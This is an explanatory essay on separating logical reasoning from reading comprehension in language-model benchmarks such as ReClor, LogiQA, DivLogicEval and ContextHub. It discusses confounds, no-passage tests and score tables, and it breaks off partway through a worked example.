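# Separating logical reasoning from text understanding in benchmarks for language models

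## Why a reasoning score also measures reading

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and researchers compare such models using benchmarks, which are sets of problems with answer keys. In a reasoning benchmark, the answers follow from information in the problems themselves, such as logic exercises, puzzles or exam questions about a short passage. The score is the share of problems the model answers correctly. Because the problems are written as text, the score depends on reading as well as reasoning, though most people take it as a measure of how well the model reasons. A model may answer wrongly because it drew a bad inference, misread a sentence or relied on prior assumptions about the subject, and all three errors lower the score equally.

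Here is one short argument in three versions.

- Letters: If A or B, then C. Not C. Therefore, not B.
- Everyday prose: If the baby cries or the phone rings, the dog barks. The dog did not bark. Therefore, the phone did not ring.
- Technical prose: Administration of amphotericin B or furosemide results in hypokalaemia. The patient did not develop hypokalaemia. Therefore, the patient did not receive furosemide.

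In each version, the first two statements are the premises and the last is the conclusion. The logical form of an argument is the structure that remains without its subject matter. It is the same in every version, but the reader needs different things to follow each one. The version in letters requires only some familiarity with the notation. The technical version has no "if", so the reader has to infer it from "results in". Someone who has never heard of the two drugs (an antifungal and a diuretic) or of hypokalaemia (low potassium in the blood) can still treat the three words as letters. A nurse, however, knows that many patients take furosemide and keep a normal potassium level, and so has to set aside the thought that the first premise is false.

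An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The premises need not actually be true, so it is correct to set aside whether they are when judging validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* illustrates this with an argument from "If we charge high fees for university, only the rich will enroll", which is valid whether or not high fees have that effect. Plausibility is how well a statement fits what people know of the world, whether or not it follows from anything. When subject matter changes a reader's judgments of validity, psychologists call this a content effect. They also call it belief bias when the plausibility of the conclusion causes the change.

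Validity in this sense belongs to deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In induction, one infers a likely conclusion from observed frequencies. For example, if 96 per cent of a college's students speak French and Louise is a student there, one infers that she speaks it. In abduction, one infers the hypothesis that would best explain some facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), two people who had ended their friendship are seen jogging together, and one infers that they have made up. Deduction is the easiest of the three to score. Keeping worldly knowledge out of the score also makes most sense for deduction, since the inference about the joggers depends a good deal on knowing how people behave.

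### From text to answer

Suppose a test gives the two premises about the dog and asks whether the phone rang, allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". The correct answer is "no". To reach it, a reader has to parse the sentences, decide what words such as "if" and "or" mean, identify the logical form, draw the inference, and report the result. Human readers and language models need not do these things separately or in that order, but a failure at any of them can make the answer wrong. In this example, a single error at any step leads to "cannot tell".

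| Step | Error | Why the answer becomes "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the sentences | The reader skips "not" and believes that the dog barked | The baby alone may have set the dog off |
| Settle the small words | The reader takes "or" to mean "one or the other but not both" | A silent dog now fits two cases: neither sound, or both at once |
| Recover the logical form | The reader turns the rule round: if the dog barks, the baby is crying or the phone is ringing | The reversed rule covers only a barking dog |
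| Infer | The reader has the right form but works only forwards, from the "if" part to the "then" part | No rule starts from a silent dog |
| Report the answer | The reader writes "No, it cannot have rung", and a marking program searches the reply for "cannot" | The program files the reply under "cannot tell" |

Only the fourth row shows a failure of inference. Some misreadings don't affect the score. By the standards of a logic textbook, a reader who takes "if" to mean "if and only if" has misunderstood the first premise, but still answers "no" and gets the mark.

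The last row describes a common problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific output format, which can be hard for a model to produce. It recommends testing such side tasks separately to get a baseline, and checking any program that extracts answers.

Mathematics teachers met the same problem long before language models existed. In the mid-1970s the Australian language educator M. Anne Newman divided the solving of a written problem into reading, comprehension, transformation (turning the words into a calculation), process skills (carrying it out) and encoding (writing the answer down). White, in *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis*, lists the interview prompts for these steps, which have the pupil read the question aloud, say what it asks, say how to find the answer,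 work it out aloud and write it down. Ellerton and Clements (1996), in *Newman Error Analysis*, report such interviews with 206 Year 7 pupils in Malaysia and Australia. One question asked how many boys were in a room of 20 children with four more girls than boys. In Malaysia 90% of the answers were wrong, and in Australia 59% were. The interviewers traced most of these errors (78% and 86%) to transformation and none to the calculation, so a wrong answer to that question was poor evidence that a child could not subtract.

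Newman's method records only the first breakdown, so when a pupil misunderstands the question, we don't learn whether they would also have got the sum wrong. White describes a variant by Casey in which interviewers helped the pupil past each error and continued, so they could find several errors on one question.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, made a similar division for models. In one of their problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They asked for the amount she earned, for only the expression, 12 × (50/60), or for the value of the expression when it was supplied. They also replaced the numbers with letters and asked for the expression again. The models were small and medium-sized ones from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, and without writing out intermediate steps they set up expressions better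 than they evaluated them. When four of the models could write out their steps, their scores rose by an average of 58.7 percentage points for evaluating expressions, but only 6.7 for setting them up with letters. These models therefore failed mostly at the calculation, whereas the pupils failed mostly before reaching it. Final answers alone could not have revealed this difference, and it would have been largely wrong to interpret the models' low scores as a failure to understand the problems.

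### What "if", "some" and "unless" mean

At the second step, a reader's answer can differ from the answer key without either being wrong. In classical logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. The promise "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you 50 dollars" is therefore consistent with paying someone who doesn't mow it. In conversation, though, almost everyone hears that promise as "if and only if". They hear "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" differently again, as saying that the pizza is there whether or not you're hungry.

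Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave items of both kinds to 313 people and 25 models in four languages. A typical item stated that the lawn had not been mowed, quoted the promise to Paul, and asked whether Paul got the money. The correct answer in their key was "no", although in a logic textbook it would be "cannot tell". The human participants made the conversational inferences in every language. Some models ignored those inferences and followed the truth table perfectly. This counted against them here, but would have earned them full marks in a logic test.

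The textbook reading of "if" is also an unsafe default. It allows the inference from "If it rains today, it won't rain heavily" to "If it rains heavily today, it won't rain", which nobody should accept. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models largely reject this pattern, as people do. An answer key based on the textbook reading would count those rejections as errors.

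"Some" also has two meanings. In logic it means "at least one, possibly all", but in conversation it usually suggests "not all". Haida, Crnič and Grodzinsky (2018), in *Linguistic barriers to logical reasoning*, revisit a 1983 experiment in which 94% of participants accepted the step from "Some Ms are Ks" to "Some Ms are not Ks". The step is logically invalid, but if participants took the premise to include "not all", the conclusion follows and they reasoned well. However, 73% of the same participants also accepted the step from "All Ms are Ks" to "Some Ms are Ks", which is hard to reconcile with a "not all" reading. Haida and colleagues suggest that many people read "not all" into premises but not into conclusions. They may be right, but not every error should be blamed on misreading. Stenning, Yule and Cox (1996), in *Quantifier Interpretation and Syllogistic Reasoning*, observed that researchers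 often assumed such an explanation on evidence that was "less than convincing".

In logic, "unless" means "if not". "The shop opens unless it snows" means "if it does not snow, the shop opens", which leaves open what happens when it snows. Most people would take the sentence to mean that the shop stays closed on snowy days.

A language model's reading of a sentence can also change with its settings. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model fixed and varied only its "thinking", the working text it wrote before answering. They gave it sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believed "Not all boys play". With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B chose the conversational reading less often, by 28.2 percentage points for "some" and 36.4 for "or". The shift towards the literal reading appeared, for one word or both, in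 30 of 40 open models and in GPT-5, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved 8.9 points the other way on "some". The study measured readings, not logic scores, but the second row of the table above shows why the finding matters for logic scores. If a model does better on logic problems after longer thinking, part of the gain may come from starting to read "or" as the answer key does.

### Three things that get into the score

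A confound is anything other than the ability being tested that affects the score. Testing specialists call the resulting differences in scores construct-irrelevant variance. Three confounds matter most for reasoning problems, and each can raise or lower scores.

The first is contextual wording. An abstract version of a problem uses letters, symbols or meaningless strings, while a contextual version puts the same intended logical form into ordinary sentences about some subject. The story of the dog can help, because a reader who pictures a noise setting off a dog is unlikely to reverse the rule. It can also hurt, because a reader who remembers that real dogs sleep through telephones may answer "cannot tell" for a reason the problem's author never considered. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that context tended to raise the scores of weaker models and lower those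 of stronger ones.

Domain vocabulary lets test-takers draw on outside knowledge, which can raise or lower their scores. Suppose a test includes the rule that furosemide always makes a patient's potassium fall too low. The first question is whether this happened to a patient who received the drug. Someone who knows that furosemide tends to lower potassium can answer "yes" without reading the rule. The second question is whether a patient whose potassium stayed normal received furosemide. The rule implies "no", but the same person answers "cannot tell" and loses the mark because they know that the drug often leaves potassium within the normal range.

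Surface features of the text, such as word order, spelling, notation and length, also affect the score. "The dog barks if the baby cries or the phone rings" has the same logic and subject as the original, with the parts in another order. Models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so an odd spelling can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. A long problem gives a model more chances to miss a "not". Surface features can also lead to a right answer without reasoning. A reader who answers "no" whenever the last premise contains a negative gets the dog question right, and a model may recall an answer when the wording resembles a problem in its training data. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, treats inconsistent performance across minor variations of a problem as one of its three main types of failure.

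### Four kinds of remedy

The most direct remedy is a no-passage test, in which the model sees the question and the answer options without the premises or passage it needs. If it still scores clearly above guessing, it is drawing on something else, such as knowledge of the subject or clues in the options. This does not prove that the model ignores the passage when it has one.

Other researchers change the text and keep the logic. They turn prose into letters, move a problem to another subject or language, or put in nonce words, which are invented words with no meaning, such as "blarg". This is usually called obfuscation when the aim is to hide familiar words or forms without changing the solution. The difference in score between the two versions is called a gap. The comparison is valid only if both versions need the same reasoning, as they are meant to. Replacing a word can change the reasoning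 needed. A reader who knows what a cousin is can infer from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" that Peter is Greg's cousin, but can't infer that Peter is Greg's "blarg" without a definition. Adding information can also change the reasoning needed. If the technical argument above had given the patient's potassium as 4.1 millimoles per litre, instead of denying hypokalaemia, the reader would have needed an extra premise about what counts as low.

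A test can also set logic against belief. "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; so whales can walk" is valid, but its conclusion is implausible. "All dogs are animals; some animals bark; so some dogs bark" is invalid, but its conclusion is true. A reader who judges by plausibility gets both wrong. Researchers can estimate how much belief affects the answers by comparing these items with ones where logic and belief agree. This method detects little besides belief bias, so it may miss a reader who misunderstands "some".

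The remaining remedy is to score the steps separately, as Cheng and colleagues did with Weng's wages. For logic, this usually means asking the model to translate sentences into formulas and testing inference separately. A solver, a conventional program that determines what follows from a set of formulas, can check the translation. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, built a benchmark on this plan, and they concede that a task requiring an exact formula partly tests whether the model can keep to a format. More fundamentally, a model that translates badly on request may not translate at all when it answers in plain English, in which case its translation score does not explain its wrong answers.

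## Exam questions with and without their passages

Benchmark makers have borrowed many logic questions from exams written for people. For *LogiQA*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) took 8,678 questions from China's national civil-service examination and hired translators to put them into English. For *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) collected 6,138 questions from practice and past papers of the GMAT and the LSAT, which American business and law schools use for admission. Each item in both sets has a short passage, a question about it and four answer options, one of them correct.

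One LogiQA passage, about a river called Flower Bay, shows how much of the work is reading. Slightly shortened, it runs:

- Salmon can't swim here if there is a dam downstream.
- Salmon swim here only if the trees on the shore have lost their leaves.
- If many sea eagles and brown bears gather here, the salmon are migrating.
- Many salmon are swimming here now.

The question is which of four statements follows: (A) the trees are bare, (B) many eagles and bears are there, (C) there is a dam downstream, or (D) eagles and bears eat salmon.

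The answer is A, which follows in one step if the reader understands "only if" correctly. Someone who takes it to mean "if" gets the rule that salmon come whenever the trees are bare. We then can't infer anything about the trees from the presence of salmon, and none of the four options follows. A reader might choose B by reversing the third rule, under which eagles and bears are a sign of salmon but salmon may come without them. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, chose C, and Liu, Cui and colleagues think it overlooked the "not" in the rule about the dam. The passage doesn't imply D, but D is true of real eagles and bears and would explain why they gather, so a well-informed person who saw only the options would have good reason to pick it.

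ReClor tests much more than deduction. Yu and colleagues sorted its test questions into 17 types, and only 4.6% asked what follows logically from some premises. The most common types were finding a flaw in an argument (11.7%) and finding an assumption it depends on (11.4%). One question states that drivers who choose to keep their headlights on all the time have fewer collisions, but that making everyone do so doesn't reduce collisions, and asks what would explain this. The correct option is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require it. This is abduction, and the question would make no sense to a reader who didn't know that careful drivers crash less, which the passage never states.

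The later LogiEval, presented in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), is broader still. It has 6,235 exam questions in Chinese and English, in ten formats that include syllogisms, invented codes and family relationships. A little over half are deductive. Seven models from 2025 scored between 78.7% and 81.4% overall, but their scores on individual formats varied widely. Grok 3 scored 91.7% on the invented codes and 51.9% on syllogisms, while DeepSeek-R1 scored about 73% on both. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 38.0% on a harder subset of 1,617 questions that a small model got wrong in at least two of three attempts. Liu, Ding and colleagues call LogiEval independent of specialised knowledge, but scores on whole questions can't confirm that.

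### Taking the passage away

The no-passage test removes the passage but keeps the question. Some researchers also remove the question and show only the answer options, or show only the question if the test has no options. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right on average.

Researchers first ran such tests by training a model on thousands of incomplete questions with their answers, which lets it learn the quirks of one dataset. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) adapted the method to large language models by prompting them with only the answer options. A prompted model is given few or no examples, so its score depends more on what it learned in earlier training.

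On LogiQA, RoBERTa scored 35.3% with whole questions and 28.9% without the passages. Liu, Cui and colleagues concluded that the dataset had no strong bias. But RoBERTa scored only about ten points above guessing with the passages, and it was still about four points above guessing without them.

ReClor's answer options contained more clues to the correct answer. Yu and colleagues trained five models of the time on the options alone, and the models averaged about 42 to 43% on the test set. Some of the clues were visible in the training data, where correct options were slightly longer than wrong ones and 15 of the 23 uses of "motive" were in correct options.

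They then used these models to divide the 1,000 test questions. They trained each model four times from different random starting points, and if any one model got a question right all four times, they put it in an "easy" set. Random guessing would get about four of the 1,000 questions right all four times, since the probability for each is (1/4)⁴. Each model got between 200 and 245 right all four times. The easy set contained 440 questions in total, and the other 560 became the "hard" set. The table gives accuracy for RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of one of the five models, and for graduate students.

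| Who answered, and what they saw | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, question and options | 45.8% | 72.0% | 25.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, everything | 55.6% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| The same, after extra training on reading questions | 65.1% | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Graduate students, everything | 63.0% | 57.1% | 67.2% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that models were good at exploiting biases in the data and poor at logical reasoning. The table supports the claim about biases better than the claim about reasoning. Scores on the hard set are low partly because it consists of questions that options-only models could not reliably answer, so a similar model scores below 25% when given only the options. Adding the passage and question raised RoBERTa-large's score by 17.5 percentage points on the hard set and only 6 on the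 easy one, so it was using the text, mostly on questions where the options were not enough. The students did worse on easy questions than on hard ones, but this may be due to chance, as there were only ten students with ten questions each.

The extra training in the fourth row came from RACE, a collection of English reading exams for Chinese schoolchildren. According to an analysis that Yu and colleagues cite, about 70% of RACE questions need only word matching, paraphrase or reasoning from a single sentence. Yet training on them raised the hard score by 14.3 points. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that such training improves logical reasoning. It seems at least as likely that poor text understanding had been lowering the model's score on ReClor. However, a smaller RoBERTa gained nothing on LogiQA from the same training.

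### What a drop in score can show

Answering multiple-choice questions from the options alone may take some skill, even though it looks like cheating. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models the options from three tests of knowledge without the questions. GPT-5 picked the right answer for 55.7% of the items from ARC, a set of school science questions. Sometimes the method was crude. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. This was correct, although the missing question was about chemical reactions that give off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove as the correct answer, this method no longer worked.

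In other cases the models inferred the question from the answer options and then answered it. On ARC, the question they inferred matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when their answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. These figures rest on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they chose their answers, and Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Still, a high score on the options alone is a reason to inspect the questions.

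If a model scores well with the passage and no better than guessing without it, it needed the passage but may not have reasoned from it. It could have chosen the option that shares the most words with the passage. That method scores only 28.4% on LogiQA, so it can't explain a high score there, but it may work better on other question sets. The passage could also have led the model to use facts it already had about the subject that point to the right option.

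Memorisation is a harder problem, because a test without passages can't distinguish it from reasoning. Yu and colleagues took their questions from public websites and books, which may also be in a model's training data. If a model has memorised a question with its answer and relies on the passage to recognise the question, removing the passage will lower its score, just as it would if the model had been reasoning.

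### Deleting one example at a time

One way round this is to remove enough of a problem that the model should no longer be able to solve it, but so little that the model could still recognise it. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) does this with puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Each puzzle gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. The examples are meant to contain everything the solver needs.

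The Question Damage Score, D_Q(j), is the number of questions that need at least one word found in example j and in no other example, so deleting example j would remove that word. The score treats a question as needing every word from the examples that appears in the question or its official answer. A puzzle is "robust" if all its examples score zero and "fragile" otherwise. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 were fragile.

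One puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, has six examples. Only the third, *samano tathāgato hoti* ("The philosopher is enlightened"), contains *hoti* ("is"). Two questions need that word. One asks for the English of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the other asks for the Pali of "The meaning of the world is god". Majmudar and Filatova mark these two as damaged, but their formula also counts "The philosopher sits down", because *samano* occurs only in the third example as well. D_Q(3) is therefore 3.

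A good solver could probably still answer all three. The fourth example has *samane* for "philosophers", and other nouns in the puzzle show that a singular subject ends in *-o*, so "philosopher" as a subject is *samano*. The puzzle also gives the words for king, god and village, so the first damaged question reads "king, village's, god, *hoti*", and "is" is the obvious guess for *hoti*. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that a solver may rebuild a lost word from its parts, and they don't claim that damaged questions are strictly unsolvable. They also describe their word count as a conservative lower bound on the damage, but it overstates the damage in this puzzle.

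GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each attempted three versions of every puzzle: complete, with a random example deleted, and with the highest-scoring example deleted. They were instructed to use only the information given and to write "N/A" where it was not enough. Deleting the highest-scoring example lowered Gemini's accuracy from 73.0% to 66.2%, GPT's from 42.5% to 40.6% and Claude's from 31.3% to 29.3%. Only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. With no examples, the models still scored between 15% and 27%. LingOly-TOO, a set of such puzzles in altered spelling, had also tested models without examples.

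The models seldom pointed out that something was missing. Of the 106 shortened puzzles, GPT declined none because of a deletion, Gemini declined two, and Claude declined 21. Claude declined almost as often after a random deletion as after a damaging one.

Majmudar and Filatova also gave Gemini the answer key and asked whether each shortened puzzle still supported the original answers. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini answered no for at least one shortened version but then scored at least as well on it as on the complete puzzle. On a Cherokee puzzle, its accuracy rose from 70% on the complete version to 90% on a shortened one. They list memory, knowledge of related languages, and inference that their measure doesn't capture as possible explanations.

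Chance is another possible explanation. Each model attempted each version once, and answers vary from run to run. The accuracies are also averages over whole puzzles, and the deletion left most of each puzzle's questions intact. Gemini got 88% on the Pali puzzle before and after the deletion, but that doesn't tell us how it did on the three damaged questions. Comparing damaged and undamaged questions within the same puzzle, over several runs, would be much more informative, and the published scores for each example make that possible.

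### Questions that common sense can't answer

An alternative to removing text is to write questions that outside knowledge doesn't help answer. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DivLogicEval* that ReClor and LogiQA mix logic with common sense, so a model may score high with little logical reasoning. To test this, they told GPT-3.5 to answer "without performing any logical reasoning". Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0, a revised edition. On their own benchmark, DivLogicEval, it fell from 32.2% to 28.6%.

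This experiment is weak evidence, and the headlights question supports Chung and colleagues' argument better. It isn't clear what a model does differently when told not to reason, and they concede that the instruction may not stop it from reasoning. The changes in score are also small. In the paper's main results, GPT-3.5 scored 29.6% on DivLogicEval, only one percentage point above its score when told not to reason.

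The questions in DivLogicEval began as statements such as "if A or B, then C", which a program built from letters. A solver sorted possible conclusions into those that follow and those that don't, and the program discarded any that followed from a single statement. The program then replaced the letters with unrelated everyday sentences. GPT-3.5 added connecting phrases and corrected the grammar, and people checked the 900 questions in the test set. Depending on the question, the model has to pick the option that follows, the option that doesn't, or the missing premise.

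In one question from a benchmark meant to concentrate on logic, if a crowd is waiting at a bus terminal, or if Beck's first contribution will appear on Monday evening, then James and Ella killed a woman. They did not kill her, so no crowd is waiting. Knowledge about bus terminals does not help in reaching that conclusion. The paper uses this question as its example of a failure, but GPT-4 failed because it misread the text. It took the crowd as a stated fact, when it was only part of a condition.

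The design makes such errors more likely because it often words the same statement in two ways, so the reader has to notice that "people form a line, waiting for the bus" refers to the same crowd. When Chung and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a version in symbols, its accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 32.2% in prose. The prose lowered its score, but it still got most of the questions wrong in symbols.

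DivLogicEval also has its own scoring rule, called PartialCircular, which penalises guessing. The model answers each question four times, with the options rotated so that each one appears in every position. Its score for the question is

(c / 4) × (1 − H)

where c is the number of correct answers and H measures how scattered the choices are, from 0 if the model always picks the same option to 1 if it picks each option once. (H is the entropy of the choices, with logarithms to base 4.) Suppose it picks the correct option twice and two different wrong ones once each. Then c is 2 and H is 0.75, so the score is 0.125, where ordinary accuracy would give 0.5. A model that always answers "A", whatever is there, gets 0. The rule deals with one surface feature, the order of the options, and leaves the mixture of reading and reasoning as it was.

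Seven models from 2023 and 2024 had accuracies between 29.6% and 34.0%, not far above guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 51.3%, but on only 40 questions. Four computer science graduate students, who had passed a screening test in symbolic logic, averaged 86.7% on 60 questions. The prompt told the models to give a letter without explanation, and only o1-preview works through a problem before replying. The other seven therefore had to answer immediately, and they might have scored much higher if they could have written out their reasoning first.

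### Current models on exam questions

*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large models, still uses ReClor's 1,000 test questions and describes the best models as struggling with them. Results on the LSAT, one of ReClor's two main sources, make that hard to believe. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight models on the April 2025 LSAT, which came out after the developers had collected their training data. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly. On 1,037 older questions, the five strongest models scored between 97.2% and 98.8%. Shuffling the answer options made almost no difference, so rotating them would have lowered these scores only a little. Two much smaller models scored 57% and 63%.

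Ku did not run the models without the passages, so we don't know how many questions they could have answered from the options alone. But clues in the options could explain scores this high only if they gave away nearly every answer, and the models can't have memorised a test that didn't exist when they were trained. They must have both read and reasoned well on almost every question, or used the passage in some other way that worked just as well.

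Ku tried to separate reading from reasoning by switching off the models' thinking and comparing the effect on the LSAT's logical reasoning and reading comprehension questions. On the older tests, Claude Opus 4 lost 3.9 percentage points on logical reasoning and 0.2 on reading comprehension, while GPT-5 lost 3.8 and 2.7. Ku suggests that thinking helps inference more than comprehension, which fits Claude's results better than GPT-5's. But the logical reasoning questions also have passages, and Kou and colleagues found that thinking changes how models read "some" and "or", so part of the gain could come from closer reading. Even with thinking off, both models got at least 94% on each kind of question.

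Scores are now so high that exam questions no longer distinguish the strongest models, and a few more right answers would reveal little about how a model reached them. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats question sets such as ReClor and LogiQA as useful samples of performance, but proposes instead testing whether a model stays correct when the same problem appears in equivalent forms and at different sizes.

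## The same formula in letters and in prose (ContextHub)

An exam question has only one wording, so a model's score on it doesn't show how the model would do on the same logic worded differently. Hua and colleagues built ContextHub, the benchmark behind *Disentangling Logic*, to allow that comparison. Every problem in it starts as a formula. A program fills the formula with meaningless strings to make the abstract version, and a language model turns the formula into English prose about geography, religion or some other subject to make the contextual versions. If both kinds of version need the same reasoning, a model that solves the abstract one but fails a contextual one must be having trouble with the text. Hua and colleagues conclude that their approach "effectively separates logical reasoning from textual comprehension". Whether it does depends largely on how closely the prose follows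 the formulas.

### Formulas from trees

The formulas come from a generator that Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *DyVal*. They wanted fresh problems for every test, so that no model could have memorised them. For a logic problem, the program draws a tree. The leaves are basic statements, each either true or false. Every point above them negates one statement or joins two with "and" or "or", until a single statement remains at the root. The program then writes the tree out as facts and rules:

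- aaa is True.
- aab is False.
- (aaa or aab) → aac.

The task is to find the value of aac, which is True. In DyVal's instructions to the model, "A → B" means that B is true if A is true. If A is false, B is undetermined and the answer is "N/A".

In a deductive problem, the model gets the values of the leaves and has to find the value of the root. In what both papers call an abductive problem, it gets the value of the root and has to find the value of a leaf. That value either follows with certainty or is N/A, so these problems are deductions that run backwards through the rules, not abduction in the usual sense, which involves likelihood.

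The depth of the tree sets the difficulty. ContextHub's levels 1 to 4 have depths of 2 to 5. A level 1 problem has one rule, and the two level 4 problems printed in the paper have 14 each. The number of possible deductive problems also grows quickly with depth. If T(d) is the number of different trees of depth d, then T(1) = 2, since a leaf is true or false, and

T(d) = 2 × T(d − 1)² + T(d − 1)

because "and" and "or" each join two smaller trees, and "not" takes one. This makes 10 trees at level 1, and Hua and colleagues used them all. At level 4 it makes about 15.6 billion, of which they used 40.

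### From formulas to stories

The subjects are top-level categories from Wikipedia, such as "Health and fitness" and "Philosophy and thinking". Hua and colleagues left out history because a model could answer many of its questions from known facts. For each formula, Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, received a topic within the subject, wrote a sentence for every variable, and combined the sentences into a paragraph. For the abstract version, a program could replace the variables with strings such as "vxkgr" without using a language model.

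The paper reports 18,240 problems, made from 256 formulas with five versions in each of 12 subjects and five more in strings. But those counts give 256 × 5 × 13 = 16,640 problems, and the paper lists only 11 subjects.

Claude 3 Opus also screened the problems it had written for contradictions and for questions that common knowledge could answer. Five annotators with doctorates then reviewed samples and suggested changes to the prompts. In the 2024 version of the paper, Hua and colleagues describe a final check of 220 problems per level. The annotators found that every problem at levels 1 to 3 matched its formula, as did 96.36% at level 4. Between 93.18% and 96.36% of the problems passed a check on facts.

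In that second check, the annotators had to make sure that a problem didn't contradict the facts and that nobody could answer it by recalling them. These aims conflict, because the closer a problem keeps to the facts, the easier it is to answer without the premises.

### Mountains, uplift and erosion

In one of the level 1 problems, knowledge of the subject could pull against the answer. In strings, the rule is (vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz, ybyz is False, and the question is the value of caunc. The prose version, slightly shortened, runs:

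- If an area has experienced significant uplift or powerful erosion, it will have tall, steep mountains.
- This area does not have tall, steep mountains.
- Can it be determined if powerful erosion has shaped the land?

This argument has the same logical form as the one about the dog and the telephone. The solution uses modus tollens, the rule that "if p, then q" and "not q" together imply "not p". There are no mountains, so there was neither significant uplift nor powerful erosion, and the answer is False.

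Someone who knows geology may find this hard to accept, because erosion wears mountains down, and a long period of powerful erosion tends to leave flat land. They might answer that erosion probably did shape the land, or that there is no way to tell. If the question had been about uplift, which raises mountains, the same knowledge would have helped.

We don't know whether this particular problem misled any model, but it could have. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites experiments by Balappanawar and colleagues that found content effects in various inference rules of propositional logic, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not" that ContextHub uses.

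### Scores in strings and in prose

Hua and colleagues scored each model with an average F1. For each possible answer, such as True, they computed

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the problems on which the model correctly gave that answer, FP those on which it gave the answer wrongly, and FN those on which it should have given the answer but didn't. They then averaged the F1 values of the possible answers. A perfect score is 100.

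A score near 33 shows almost no ability on the deductive problems. Hua and colleagues report equal numbers of True, False and N/A answers across the dataset, but under DyVal's definition of the arrow, no deductive problem can have the answer False. The rules can only be used to prove that something is true, never that the root is false. If half the answers are True and half N/A, a model that always gives one of those two answers scores 33.3. Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest model, mostly scored between 30 and 38.

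The table gives deductive scores for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B. The prose columns show the average over the nine subjects for which the paper reports numbers, with the lowest and highest subject scores in brackets.

| Level | GPT-4o, strings | GPT-4o, prose | LLaMA-3.1-8B, strings | LLaMA-3.1-8B, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 82.4 (67.4–89.5) | 78.3 | 84.9 (76.3–90.0) |
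| 2 | 98.5 | 68.3 (62.7–74.5) | 51.8 | 69.6 (66.4–77.1) |
| 3 | 91.7 | 53.6 (45.8–62.0) | 51.5 | 55.7 (49.0–61.1) |
| 4 | 83.5 | 45.6 (39.8–52.9) | 45.1 | 49.0 (44.0–55.2) |

GPT-4o did far better in strings than in prose, and LLaMA-3.1-8B did the opposite, which fits the general finding that context helps weaker models and hurts stronger ones. Hua and colleagues' other results fit it only loosely. Qwen1.5-7B, which is also small, did better in strings at level 1 (72.6, against an average of 61.7 in prose). Qwen1.5-110B, one of the largest models, scored almost the same in both at level 2.

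GPT-4o's gap widened from about 18 points at level 1 to 38 at levels 3 and 4, as one might expect if each extra sentence added another chance of misreading. But misreading alone can't easily explain the prose scores, because LLaMA-3.1-8B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o in prose at every level. GPT-4o was much better at the formulas, and it would be strange if it read English so much worse that such a small model could overtake it. It seems more likely that scores on the prose problems depend on something other than careful reading followed by sound logic.

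### Stories that don't match their formulas

Zhu and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty in *DyVal*, where they asked GPT-4 to turn 9 + 3 − √4 into a realistic problem. GPT-4 wrote about a warehouse with room for 9 crates and an extra area for 3 more. The owner buys 4 special crates that stack into the space of 2, and the question asks for the warehouse's "new total storage capacity". GPT-4 had worked out the square root itself and put the result in the story. The formula gives 10, but buying crates doesn't change a warehouse's capacity, so a literal reader would answer 12. Zhu and colleagues decided that such rewriting was too hard to verify and left it for future work. Some of the same team later did that work in ContextHub, and some of its printed examples have similar faults.

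One level 2 problem is about Bayesian statistics, where a "prior" probability expresses what one believes before seeing new data. In the formula, the last rule is (kottz or zkx) → pofk, and pofk is false, so kottz is false too. Since (not ttjmx) → kottz, the answer key should have True for ttjmx, which stands for "The prior probability is a uniform distribution".

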